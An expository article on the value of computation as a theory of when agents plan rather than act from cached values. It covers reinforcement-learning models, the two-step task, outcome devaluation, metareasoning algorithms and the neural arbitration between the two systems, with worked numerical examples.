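# The value of computation as a theory of when agents plan

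## Planning, cached behavior and the tests that separate them

The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from further thought, minus the time and effort that thought takes. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence use the idea to explain when an agent works out what to do and when it repeats what it has done before. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe an everyday case in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. Someone who has moved house can plan a new route home from work, but may turn toward the old address while talking to a friend or listening to the radio, despite knowing where home now is.

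### Two ways to value an action

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as being at a particular junction on the way home. An action is something the agent can do there, such as turning left, and each action leads, with some probability, to another state. A reward is a number for how good or bad the immediate result is, and it depends on what the agent currently wants. As Dolan and Dayan (2013) point out in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, water is worth more to a thirsty animal. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and carries on from there. Turning left at the junction brings no immediate reward, but it has a high value because it leads home.

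An agent can simply store such values and correct them by trial and error. After each action it compares what it got (the immediate reward plus the stored value of the state it has reached) with what it expected (the stored value of the action). The difference is the prediction error, and the agent moves the stored value some fraction of the way toward the new evidence:

new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

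To choose, the agent looks up the stored numbers and takes the action with the highest one. This is cached behavior, or model-free control. The numbers become accurate only after many repetitions, but each choice takes almost no computation.

Planning, or model-based control, requires a model of the environment that records which actions lead to which states and the reward in each state. The agent uses the model to follow possible sequences of actions from its present state and add up the rewards along each one. Dolan and Dayan describe this as searching a decision tree, which grows fast. A driver with three options at each of ten junctions faces 3^10, or 59,049, possible routes. The search takes time and working memory, and cutting it short makes the result less accurate.

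A planner and a cached agent respond differently when the goal changes. Suppose that arriving home is worth 10 points and the drive takes away 2, so the left turn has a stored value of 8. The driver then moves, and the old house is worth nothing. A planner replaces the 10 in its model with a 0, and the next time it computes the value of the left turn, it gets −2. The cached agent still has the stored 8. As Drummond and Niv explain, a stored value does not keep a record of the parts that were added together, so the agent cannot subtract the part that came from the old house. It has to make the turn, arrive at the old house and receive less reward than it expected. With a learning rate of one half, and the whole drive treated as a single step, the stored value goes from 8 to 3, then to 0.5, then to −0.75, so the agent makes three wasted trips before it rates the turn as worse than doing nothing.

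A cached agent has the same trouble when the roads change as when the goal changes. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a commuter who has driven one route for weeks when a shortcut opens. A planner who hears about the shortcut can add it to their model of the roads and take it that evening. A cached agent still assigns a high value to the familiar route and has no value stored for the shortcut, because it has never tried it.

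Cached behavior can be rational. In a stable environment the stored values converge on the correct ones, and Gershman and colleagues note that the benefit of less computation can then outweigh the loss of flexibility. The line between planning and cached control is also not perfectly sharp, because an agent can use its model in idle moments to rehearse actions and revise their stored values. Reinforcement learning researchers call this technique Dyna, and Dolan and Dayan discuss it as a possible function of the brain's replay of past experience. A driver who had spent the evening imagining the new way home might have up-to-date cached values by morning. Only planning responds at once to a change of goal, but an agent that has had time to rehearse can update its cached values without first making a real mistake.

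### The two-step task

Planning and cached behavior usually lead to the same action, because the stored value of a well-practised action is close to the value that a planner would compute. Experimenters therefore need a situation in which the two strategies lead to different actions. For human subjects, they usually use the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011 and which now exists in several versions. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, designed the version described here so that planning would earn more points than cached behavior.

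Each trial begins at random in one of two starting states. The player has two seconds to choose between two spaceships, A and B in one state or C and D in the other. A and C always fly to a red planet, and B and D always fly to a purple one. On each planet, one alien gives the player treasure or "antimatter", worth between +5 and −4 points. The amounts drift from trial to trial, so the player must track which planet is currently better. The two starting states are equivalent because whenever A is a good choice, so is C. Players learn the rule in a practice phase with different planets.

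Suppose a player takes ship A and receives 4 points on the red planet. If the next trial offers A and B again, a planner and a cached agent both favor A. If it offers C and D, the reward affects only the planner's choice. The planner chooses C because C also flies to the red planet. The cached agent's stored value for C is unchanged, because the 4 points raised only the value of A, the ship it chose.

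Real players fall somewhere between these extremes, and the model-based weight, *w*, describes where. Kool and colleagues assume that the value that governs the choice of ship is a mixture:

net value = *w* × planned value + (1 − *w*) × cached value

A weight of 1 means the player only plans, and a weight of 0 means the player uses only cached values. The softmax rule then turns net values into probabilities, so the player chooses a ship more often when its advantage is larger. A parameter called the inverse temperature sets how strictly choice follows value.

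Suppose all values in the example start at 0, the learning rate is one half, and the payoff on the planet counts in full toward the ship that led there. After the 4 points, the value of the red planet and the cached value of A are both 2, while the cached value of C is still 0. When C and D appear, the planned value of C is 2, so its net value is 2*w*, against 0 for D. With an inverse temperature of 1, the softmax probability of choosing C is 50% if *w* is 0, 73% if *w* is 0.5, and 88% if *w* is 1. If A and B had appeared instead, the probability of choosing A would have been 88% whatever the value of *w*, so only the trials on which the pair changes provide information about *w*.

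Counting how often players on such trials go back to a planet that has just rewarded them is a misleading measure of the weight, because a cached agent will often go back too, even after the pair changes. A planet that gave a large reward on the last trial has usually been doing so for a while, and in that time a cached agent will have tried it from both starting states and learned a separate high value for each. Kool and colleagues therefore fit the full model to each player's whole history. They search for the weight, learning rate, inverse temperature and other parameters that make the observed sequence of choices most probable, given mild prior assumptions about some of them. One of the other parameters accounts for any tendency to press the same key again, which might otherwise be mistaken for learning.

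Kool and colleagues simulated 200 agents with known weights, fitted the model to their choices, and found a correlation of 0.68 between the true and estimated weights. That makes the estimate good enough for comparing groups but rather rough for measuring one person. The weight also doesn't show how the mixture arises. A player who blends planned and cached values on every trial could get much the same weight as one who plans on half the trials and uses cached values on the rest.

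### Outcome devaluation

The other main test, outcome devaluation, is older and comes from the study of animal learning. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a connection between a stimulus and a response, and that the reward is not part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what their actions lead to. Both accounts predict that a hungry rat will press a lever that delivers food. Outcome devaluation makes the food worthless to the rat, and the two accounts then predict different behavior.

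The procedure has three phases. First the experimenter trains the animal to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food less appealing, either by letting the animal eat its fill or by following a meal of it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally the experimenter returns the lever and counts the presses without delivering any food. An animal that chooses by using a model should press less, since it can combine what it learned separately about which food the lever gives and how appealing that food now is. An animal that relies on a stored value or a stamped-in response should press as before, because it has never pressed the lever and received the food in its less appealing state.

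The test has to run without feedback. If presses still produced food, the animal would taste something it no longer wanted, and the resulting prediction error would lower the cached value of pressing. After a few presses, an agent relying on cached values would behave like a planner, and the experiment would measure new learning instead of the effects of earlier learning.

A drop in pressing needs a comparison, since an animal may press less simply because it is full or the food has stopped coming. The rats in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* learned two actions, each of which earned a different food. They then had free access to one of the foods for an hour, followed by ten minutes in which both actions were available but neither produced food. Afterward, the researchers measured how much of each food the rats ate to check that the devaluation had worked.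 *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a different comparison. Each mouse takes the test twice, once after filling up on the flavor it had worked for and once after filling up on another flavor. The mouse is equally full both times, and only the value of the outcome differs.

### What continued responding can mean

If the animal or person goes on responding, the test does not establish that the response has become a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a person pursuing a goal can produce the same behavior. In the common human version, people press keys to earn snacks and then eat one snack until they are sick of it. They know that nobody will make them eat what they earn during the test, so they may go on collecting it for later. Some stop eating before they are full, out of embarrassment or to get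 the session over with. Others press because the alternative is to sit and do nothing, or because they have misunderstood the instructions. Ratings of how pleasant the food seems are a partial safeguard, but a fall in the average rating does not show that the food lost its appeal for each person. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and made the devalued outcome a loss, which nobody has a reason to stockpile.

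Researchers usually identify a habit by the absence of goal-directed control, and *Stimulus control of habits* acknowledges that a positive criterion has remained elusive. Even when the outcome has been perfectly devalued, continued responding shows only that the outcome's new value did not control the response, and leaves open what did.

"Habit" and "cached value" need separate definitions. A habit is a behavior, a response that a cue triggers whatever its outcome is now worth. A cached value is a mechanism that might produce such behavior. Many researchers use the terms interchangeably, but Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that a habit may involve no value at all, only a link between situation and response that strengthens each time the agent repeats the response. The two mechanisms produce the same behavior in the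 devaluation test but differ once the agent receives feedback. Disappointing outcomes lower a cached value, while a link based on repetition alone keeps strengthening with each repetition, whatever the outcome.

The same distinction applies to the two-step task, where a low model-based weight indicates reliance on cached values but not necessarily habit. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) observe that payoffs in such tasks change constantly, which should hinder habit formation, and they question whether the task and the devaluation test measure the same thing. A person's score on one is therefore weak evidence about their score on the other.

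Metacontrol is psychologists' name for the process that determines how far planning or cached behavior governs a choice, and there are four competing views of how it works. According to rational metareasoning, the theory behind the value of computation, an agent plans when the expected gain outweighs the time and effort of thinking, and otherwise acts on what it has stored. Daw and colleagues proposed instead that control goes to whichever system has the more reliable estimate of an action's value. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) argues that repetition builds habits directly, regardless of how much planning would help. Kool and colleagues suggest that people may keep a running record of how well planning and cached behavior have each worked, and so learn from experience when to plan.

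## The view that agents plan when the gain exceeds the cost of thinking

Rational metareasoning grew out of information value theory, which the decision theorist Ronald Howard proposed in 1966 to determine how much someone should pay to learn more before making a choice. According to the theory, information is worth as much as it can be expected to improve the choice. For example, a driver who would take the motorway in any traffic should pay nothing for a traffic report, because it wouldn't change the route.

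Thinking also gives an agent information, although this information comes from the agent's own computation rather than from outside. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, treats the two cases as analogous. James Matheson applied Howard's idea to computation in 1968, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) recount in *Selecting Computations*. In the same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed it as a way for a chess program to decide which lines of play to examine.

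Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, credit Good with distinguishing two kinds of rationality in 1952. A Type I agent reasons as decision theory requires, regardless of the cost of reasoning, while a Type II agent takes that cost into account. In 1967, Good also proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the choice. So while any relevant doubt remains, the cost of thinking is the only reason to stop, and only a Type II agent considers it.

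By the 1980s the question had become practical for Eric Horvitz, who was building programs to advise doctors. The programs' calculations could take longer than a patient could wait. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), written in 1987, divided the net value of a computation into the improvement in the decision and the harm done by delay. Horvitz argued that under time pressure a rough heuristic can have a higher expected value than a complete calculation, even if its answer is sure to be worse. In work published between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as a series of choices, with an explicit model of what each computation might reveal. They used this approach to control the search in a program that played the board game Othello.

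### What a computation is worth

For an agent that can do one more computation and must then act, the value of computation is

VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[U(*b*′)] − U(*b*) − cost(*c*)

Here *c* is the computation the agent is considering, and *b* is its current belief about what its actions are worth. U(*b*) is the expected value of acting now by taking the action that looks best under *b*. The computation will change the belief from *b* to *b*′. The agent cannot know *b*′ in advance, so E averages U(*b*′) over the possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The last term, cost(*c*), is the cost of the computation in the same units as the rewards, though psychologists disagree about what that cost consists of. The agent should compute if the VOC is positive and otherwise act on what it has stored.

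Suppose an agent has to choose between actions A and B. It knows that B is worth 8. Its stored value for A is 10, but it thinks A is equally likely to be worth 6 or 14. If it acts now, it takes A and gets 10 on average. If it first works out A's value by planning, then half the time it finds that A is worth 14 and takes A, as it would have done anyway. The other half of the time it finds that A is worth 6 and takes B, which is worth 2 more. The expected gain from planning is half of 2, or 1. If planning costs 1.5, the VOC is −0.5, and the agent should take A without planning.

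If all the rewards are five times larger and the cost of planning stays the same, B is worth 40 and A is worth 30 or 70. Finding out that A is bad now gains the agent 10, so the expected gain is 5. The VOC is then 3.5, so the agent should plan.

Suppose the rewards are the original ones, and after long practice the agent knows that A is worth either 9 or 11. Both are more than the 8 that B is worth, so the agent will take A whatever it finds by planning, and planning gains nothing. Multiplying all the rewards by any positive number doesn't change this. If they are multiplied by five, for example, A is worth 45 or 55 and B is worth 40, so the agent still takes A either way.

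In the example, A is equally likely to be worth *s* more or *s* less than its stored value, which is *d* higher than B's. The expected gain from planning is therefore (*s* − *d*)/2 when *s* is larger than *d*, and zero otherwise. At the start *s* was 4 and *d* was 2, and practice reduced *s* to 1. Higher stakes multiply the gain, so they make planning worthwhile only when the agent is unsure enough that planning might change its choice.

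In this theory, planning depends on what the agent believes and how certain it is, so a confidently mistaken agent may not plan even when it would benefit from correcting its mistake. If A has become worthless but the agent is still certain that it is worth 9 or 11, the agent will calculate that planning gains nothing and keep taking A.

Horvitz and his co-authors worked through a medical case in 1989. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a ventilator immediately or she may have a cardiac arrest. If she is only in mild distress, a ventilator could mean a long stay in hospital and a risk of pneumonia. Above some threshold probability of respiratory failure, doctors should use the ventilator. A computer calculates the probability from a large network of medical facts, producing a range that narrows as it runs. If the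 whole range is on one side of the threshold, finishing the calculation cannot change the recommendation and has no value. If the range includes the threshold, finishing could be very valuable.

But if the woman is in respiratory failure, the ventilator helps her less the longer the calculation runs. Delay then reduces the value of the action itself, but only in one of the patient's two possible states. Subtracting a fixed cost per computation is a common simplification that leaves out this effect. Horvitz had allowed for the effect in 1987 by letting the net value be any function of the benefit and the cost.

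### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

An agent can usually do several computations, and the result of one affects whether another is worth doing. Hay and colleagues therefore describe thinking in the same terms as acting, as a decision problem with its own states, actions and rewards. In this meta-level decision problem, a state is what the agent believes, given the results of its computations so far. The actions are the computations it could do next, plus one special action, which is to stop. Each computation moves the agent to a new state of belief and brings a reward of −*c*, where *c* now stands for the cost of one computation. Stopping ends the problem and brings the expected value of the action that looks best at that point. An agent that does *N* computations before it stops should therefore choose them so as to maximize

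E[U(belief on stopping) − *c* × *N*]

In the example with A and B, the agent can do only one computation. It starts out unsure what A is worth, and it can either stop or give up 1.5 to do the computation. The computation moves it to either a state where it knows A is worth 6 or a state where it knows A is worth 14.

This problem resembles exploration, in which an agent tries actions to find out how good they are. But an agent that tries a bad action has to put up with a bad result, while imagining a bad action takes no more effort than imagining a good one. Hay and colleagues argue that UCT, a popular method for choosing moves in games like Go, overlooks this difference. UCT simulates many possible continuations of the game and chooses which to simulate with a formula designed for a gambler who plays slot machines for real money. As a result, it spends too little time on moves that look poor,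 even when a closer look might change the decision, and it has no rule for when to stop. Sezener notes that Hay and colleagues improved on UCT just by using the value of information to choose which first move to simulate.

An agent also cannot decide what to think about by scoring each action separately, because the value of checking one action depends on the other options. Hay and colleagues give an example in which action 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, action 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the agent can find out either value at a cost of 0.2. If these are the only actions, checking only action 2 is useless, because even 0.25 is better than action 1's average of 0. Checking action 1 gains 0.25 on average, because half the time it turns out to be worth 1.5, which is 0.5 more than action 2's average. If there is also a third action that is certain to be worth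 1, checking action 2 becomes more valuable than checking action 1. It gains 0.375 on average, because the agent can take the third action if action 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25.

Some thinking can affect only later choices. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, studied an agent that chooses repeatedly between options with unknown chances of reward. They proved that an optimal agent in this task does not pursue a line of thought that leaves its present choice unchanged, because most of the future situations it could prepare for will never arise, and it can do the thinking if one does. The proof assumes that the cost of a computation is the same whenever the agent does it. A driver who rehearses a new route home during an idle evening, when the cost of thinking is low, could therefore still be acting rationally.

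No amount of computation can be worth more than the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning the exact values of uncertain actions before choosing. Hay and colleagues proved that the average number of computations an optimal agent does is at most this value divided by the cost of each computation. In the example with A and B, the value of perfect information is 1. If each computation costs 0.1, the agent should do no more than ten on average. If each costs 1.5, the limit is two-thirds of a computation, so the agent should not start. The limit applies only to the average. If the evidence keeps balancing out, an optimal agent may compute for a very long time, at a total cost greater than the decision was worth. This can happen because past costs can't be recovered, and at each point the next computation may still be worth its own cost.

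### Looking one computation ahead

Solving the meta-level problem exactly is usually too much work, so Russell and Wefald instead applied the one-step formula repeatedly. At each point, the agent considers whether doing one more computation and then acting would be better than acting immediately. Researchers call this the myopic or meta-greedy policy. It undervalues thinking because changing an agent's mind often takes more than one computation.

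Suppose that the agent in the first example cannot work out A's value with a single computation. Each computation gives it a hint about whether A is good or bad, and a hint is right three times in four. After one bad hint, the probability that A is worth 14 falls from a half to a quarter, and the expected value of A falls from 10 to 8. B is also worth 8, so the agent gains nothing by switching. After a good hint it takes A, as it would have anyway. The one-step gain from a hint is therefore 0, and a myopic agent will not give up anything to get one.

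Two bad hints in a row reduce the probability that A is good to one in ten. The expected value of A is then 6.8, so the agent gains 1.2 by taking B. Two bad hints occur 31% of the time, so an agent that asks for a second hint whenever the first is bad gains 0.375 on average. If each hint costs 0.1, the average cost is 0.15 and the net gain is 0.225. The myopic agent misses this gain because it does not ask for the first hint.

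The one-step policy's only mistake about when to stop is stopping too early. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever it continues computing, the optimal policy does too. It stops at the right time if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before, because then a first computation that is not worth doing cannot lead to a later one that is.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, devised a method that corrects for this, called Bayesian metalevel policy search. Their starting point is that the benefit of thinking, before subtracting its cost, should lie somewhere between two quantities that are easier to calculate. It is at least the gain from doing one computation and then acting, and it is at most the value of perfect information. With the hints, those limits are 0 and 1. The method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mixture:

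estimated VOC = *w*₁ × one-step gain + *w*₂ × value of perfect information + *w*₃ × value of perfect information about the relevant facts − *w*₄ × cost

The relevant facts are those the computation bears on. An agent thinking about one action out of twenty will learn little about the other nineteen, so the full value of perfect information can be much too high an estimate. The first three weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fourth is between 1 and the largest number of computations the agent could do, because the agent may do more computations after this one. In the example with hints, all the facts are relevant, so the third term can be left out. With *w*₁ and *w*₂ both at 0.5 and *w*₄ at 2, the estimate is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the agent buys the hint.

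To find good weights, the agent makes thousands of simulated decisions with different sets of weights and keeps the set that earns the most reward after subtracting the cost of thinking. It uses a search method called Bayesian optimization to choose which set to try next, so it doesn't have to try many.

Callaway and colleagues tested the method on problems small enough for them to calculate the optimal policy. In one, an agent ran as many simulated trials of two to five options as it thought worthwhile, then chose one. The learned policy earned 0.6535 on average, which is 99.1% of the optimum. The myopic policy earned 0.60, and a policy of always thinking for as long as possible earned 0.20. In another problem, the agent gave up some reward to reveal the rewards in a branching tree before choosing a path through it. The learned policy reached 98.4% of the optimum on small trees. For larger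 trees, calculating the optimum would have taken more than six hours, so they could only show that the method did better than other approximations.

The cost of computation determined how far ahead the agent needed to look. Callaway and colleagues calculated the true value of computation in a problem where the agent only had to decide when to stop computing, then checked which combination of quantities predicted it best. When each computation cost 0.001, the value of perfect information received the larger weight. When the cost was 0.1, the one-step gain minus the cost predicted the true value perfectly. Looking only one step ahead is reasonable when a second computation is rarely worth its cost.

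### The cost of deciding whether to think

The regress objection starts from a cost that the formula leaves out, the cost of deciding whether to plan. The agent in the first example decided not to plan because planning would cost 1.5 and gain only 1. If working that out had cost 2, the agent would have done better to plan straight away. It could first consider whether the calculation was worth doing, but that is another calculation with its own cost, and so on without end.

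A related objection is that even one level of metareasoning may be too hard to do well. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Horvitz and others (2015) analyzed an agent that starts with a default way of behaving and can pause at any point to improve it while the world keeps changing, such as a Mars rover that has to decide how long to plan as a sandstorm approaches. They proved that deciding optimally when to think is at most polynomially harder than running the planning algorithm to the end, so if planning takes *n* steps, the decision takes no more than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

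This is a mild result by the usual standards of computer science, since it rules out exponential growth in the added difficulty. But the rover would still have to do *n*² steps of work to decide whether to do *n*. Lin calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical" for several reasons. It takes noticeably more computation than the planning it is supposed to regulate, so the agent has to divide its time between the two, and the regress begins. The method used in the proof also runs the planner to the end to see how its recommendations would change, so the agent solves the problem before deciding whether to think about it. And the proof assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planner will progress, which real agents do not.

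Lin's planner follows a fixed course, and the agent decides only when to interrupt it. The intractability objection is stronger when the agent can also choose what to think about. Godara and Alemán represent an agent's thinking so far as the part of a decision tree it has examined, and the number of possible parts grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Deadlines also make it hard to allocate planning time. Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024), in *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, describe someone whose bus leaves in 30 minutes and who has several routes to the station, but isn't certain how long each would take to plan or travel. They proved that dividing planning time among such options is NP-hard. No known method solves all NP-hard problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think none exists.

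Both objections are convincing against perfect metareasoning, but an agent can benefit from much less. Even after accounting for the computation that metareasoning uses, the agent only needs to do better than it would by always thinking or never thinking. Sezener expects that perfect metareasoning would often do worse than none, and that a limited amount can do better than either.

One way to limit it is to use an approximation that takes little computation. Lin's team built an agent that looks one step ahead and predicts the benefit of more planning from how much its estimates improved the last time it planned. The computation this takes grows linearly with the number of actions. They tested the agent on a 100-by-100 grid with shifting winds, where the default route to the goal carried about ten times the total penalty of the best one. The agent did better than simple rules such as planning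 for a fixed time and then moving, even when the researchers picked the best fixed time in hindsight. It did poorly in a version where the wind blew it away from the goal while it was planning. Performance got worse when Lin's team had the agent look more than one step ahead, because prediction errors accumulated. The one-step policy can therefore be the better choice in practice, despite its bias toward stopping too early. Sung and colleagues similarly found that a fast heuristic for their NP-hard problem did nearly as well as a much slower search.

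Another reply is to give metareasoning a fixed budget. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, considered a calculation whose answer improves along a known curve. After *t* seconds the answer is worth 1 − e^(−*kt*), where *k* is the speed of improvement, and delay costs *c* per second. The agent should stop when another second of thought adds only as much value as it costs, which happens at

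*t* = ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*

If *k* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.04, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds. If the cost of delay doubles, it should think for only 2.23 seconds. Horvitz and Breese add a small constant, 0.01 seconds in this example, for the time it takes to apply the formula. The regress ends because the agent always uses the formula without considering whether to. But this reply depends on the agent already knowing roughly how fast its thinking improves its answers.

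An agent can also do most of its metareasoning before it faces a decision, by learning a policy in advance. Callaway and colleagues tested whether this is worthwhile in a simulated emergency. A manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives, and one computer that can simulate the storm's effect on one city at a time. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard. Each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy took one to three milliseconds to choose the next city to simulate, and even if it had taken a thousandth of an hour, the manager would have lost at most one simulation. The policy led to better decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities.

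This accounting leaves out the time it took to train the policy. Callaway and colleagues say the method makes most sense for problems that an agent faces many times, so that the gains can make up for the training time. Their method also assumes that the agent has an exact model of how its own computations work, and calculating the exact value of perfect information takes time that grows exponentially with the number of things the agent is unsure about. Other researchers have since used the value of computation in training language models.

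### The theory as a norm and as a description

The value of computation can serve as a norm for how an agent ought to think, given its beliefs, the computations available to it and their costs, or as a description of how people and animals actually think. Horvitz, Russell and Wefald were mostly concerned with the norm, since they wanted to build machines that used their time well. Psychologists who use the theory usually do so to describe behavior.

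Intractability affects the theory differently as a norm and as a description. A best policy for thinking exists even if nobody can calculate it, just as a chess position can have a best move that no player can find. So the norm can still be correct, although it is of little use to an agent that cannot approximate it. As a description, the theory doesn't have to require people to solve the meta-level problem in their heads each time they make a choice. If it did, intractability would be a serious problem for it. Godara and Alemán note that researchers typically work out what the optimal policy looks like and leave open whether the mind arrived at it through evolution, during development or on the spot.

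Proponents of this view expect people to be close to optimal because natural selection has acted on how people reason as well as on what they do. This is a reason to look for near-optimal behavior, but fairly weak evidence that it exists. Selection could just as well have produced a rough rule that worked in most situations our ancestors faced and works badly in some laboratory tasks.

The description is hard to test because nobody can observe the cost of thinking directly. Someone who takes A without planning is rational if planning would have cost them 1.5 and irrational if it would have cost them 0.5. A researcher who infers the cost from the choice can make the theory fit almost anybody. Comparing conditions is more informative. Suppose a researcher raises the rewards and has good reason to think the cost of planning has stayed the same. Then some people who did not plan before should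 start to, provided they are still unsure which action is better. People who have lost that doubt through practice should go on as before, however large the rewards become. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues based a model of animal habits on the same trade-off between what planning might reveal and what it costs.

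## The view that control goes to the more reliable system

An explanation of animal habits that predates Keramati's has no term for the time or effort that thinking takes. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that the brain runs both a planning system and a caching system, and that choices follow whichever system's estimates are likely to be more accurate. Both systems pursue the same rewards, so a habit in this account is not a lapse of self-control. After enough practice, the cached values can be more accurate than the planning system's estimates, even when the agent has plenty of time to think.

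### Where each system's uncertainty comes from

In the model, each system keeps a distribution over the possible values of each action instead of a single number. The variance of the distribution, a measure of its spread, is the system's uncertainty about the action's value. For each action, the agent uses the mean of whichever system's distribution has the smaller variance. It then chooses among the actions by the softmax rule.

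Uncertainty here means ignorance, which is different from chance. If a rat has learned that a lever delivers food with a probability of exactly 50%, it cannot predict the next result but has no uncertainty about the value of pressing.

Both systems start with no knowledge of the task, and their estimates always remain somewhat uncertain because they discount old evidence in case the task has changed. Planning has a further source of error, which Daw and colleagues call computational noise. The brain has to take shortcuts when it searches the decision tree, such as ignoring some branches, and the resulting errors accumulate with each step.

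Looking up a cached value adds almost no computational noise, but learning cached values uses experience inefficiently. Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet worth 1, and its learning rate is one half. On the first successful trial, the cached value of entering the tray rises from 0 to 0.5. The value of pressing the lever stays at 0, because entering the tray still had a value of 0 when the rat pressed the lever. On the second trial, the lever's value rises only to 0.25. A planner can learn from the first trial that pressing the lever produces food and that entering the tray obtains it, and can combine these facts immediately.

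Daw and colleagues simulated both systems on this task, starting them with equal uncertainty. Early in training, planning gave the more certain estimates for both actions. With practice, both systems' uncertainty leveled off. Evaluating the lever press takes one more step of search than evaluating tray entry, and the noise from that step left the planned value less certain than the cached one. Cached values therefore took control of the lever press, while planning kept control of tray entry. The shift in control of the lever press fits the finding that rats often keep pressing for devalued food after long training.

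When the simulated rat could also pull a chain for a different food, planning kept control of the lever press too. The same amount of experience was spread over more states and actions, and a shortage of data harms cached values more than it harms planning. Experiments with rats show a similar pattern, although the evidence about the tray is weaker. In the main experiment, the tray effect was significant only when the researchers pooled three groups of animals.

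The shift away from planning with practice depends on the computational noise. Without that noise, planning would remain the more reliable system, because it uses the same data more efficiently. The theory therefore accounts for the brain's limited computing capacity through the inaccuracy it causes in plans, not through the time or effort that planning takes.

Rats sometimes have to taste a food in its devalued state before they will work less for it. The usual explanation is that the planning system needs to learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting the food makes the planning system's estimates more certain, which allows it to take control back from the caching system. Their theory therefore predicts that rats with a disabled caching system would not need to taste the food first.

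### Estimating reliability from prediction errors

Tracking full distributions takes computation, which could cancel out the computation that cached values are supposed to save. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, proposed a shortcut that treats a system as reliable if its recent prediction errors have been small.

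The reliability of the caching system is estimated from the reward prediction errors that it already uses for learning, and it falls as the average size of recent errors rises. The reliability of the planning system comes from a Bayesian estimate of how large its state prediction errors have been. A state prediction error measures how surprising it was to arrive in a particular state. If the agent's model gave that state a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.1.

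The two reliabilities then determine *P*, the probability that the agent uses planning. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, give the equation for how *P* changes over time:

d*P*/d*t* = α(1 − *P*) − β*P*

Here α is the rate at which control moves from cached values to planning, and β is the rate at which it moves back. The first rate depends on *x*, the reliability of the cached values:

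α = *A*/(1 + e^(*Bx*))

*A* sets the size of the rate, and *B* sets how steeply it falls as the cached values become more reliable. As planning becomes more reliable, the other rate, β, falls in the same way. If both reliabilities stay constant, *P* settles at α/(α + β).

Suppose *A* is 1 and *B* is 3 for both rates. If reliability is 0.8 for cached values and 0.4 for planning, *P* settles at 26%. If the payoffs then change and the cached values' reliability drops to 0.2, *P* rises to 60%. Control therefore shifts gradually, whereas in Daw and colleagues' simulations the more certain system's estimate completely replaces the other's.

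The shortcut and Daw's variances measure slightly different things. An agent that knows a transition is a coin toss has nothing left to learn about it, but still gets a large state prediction error every time. The shortcut would rate its planning as unreliable, even though its model is correct. The shortcut can also rate planning as reliable when the agent is wrong about rewards, because state prediction errors don't measure mistakes about rewards. In his thesis, *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, Weilun Ding reports that three types of prediction error guide arbitration. He links stronger encoding of one signal he studied, a reward prediction error from the planning system, to greater reliance on cached values in people with strong obsessive-compulsive tendencies.

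Prediction errors also require feedback, so after an outcome is devalued, the cached values still count as reliable until the agent acts and gets less than it expected.

### Reliability signals in the brain

Lee and colleagues looked for these quantities with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They fitted the model to people's choices, calculated both reliabilities on each trial, and found that activity rose and fell with them in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, and in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front. The review *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* also reports that part of the anterior cingulate cortex responded to the difference between the two systems, and that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected the combined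 value of an action. Lee and colleagues suggested that arbitration works by adjusting the caching system's influence when planning should control the choice.

Kim and colleagues scanned 22 people on a related task and again found signals of both reliabilities in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex. There is also evidence for the prediction errors that feed into these reliabilities. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, a study of 28 people, reports state prediction errors in the insula and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, a study of how people weigh social information against their own experience, reports activity on the right side of the brain that overlapped with the region Lee and colleagues had identified.

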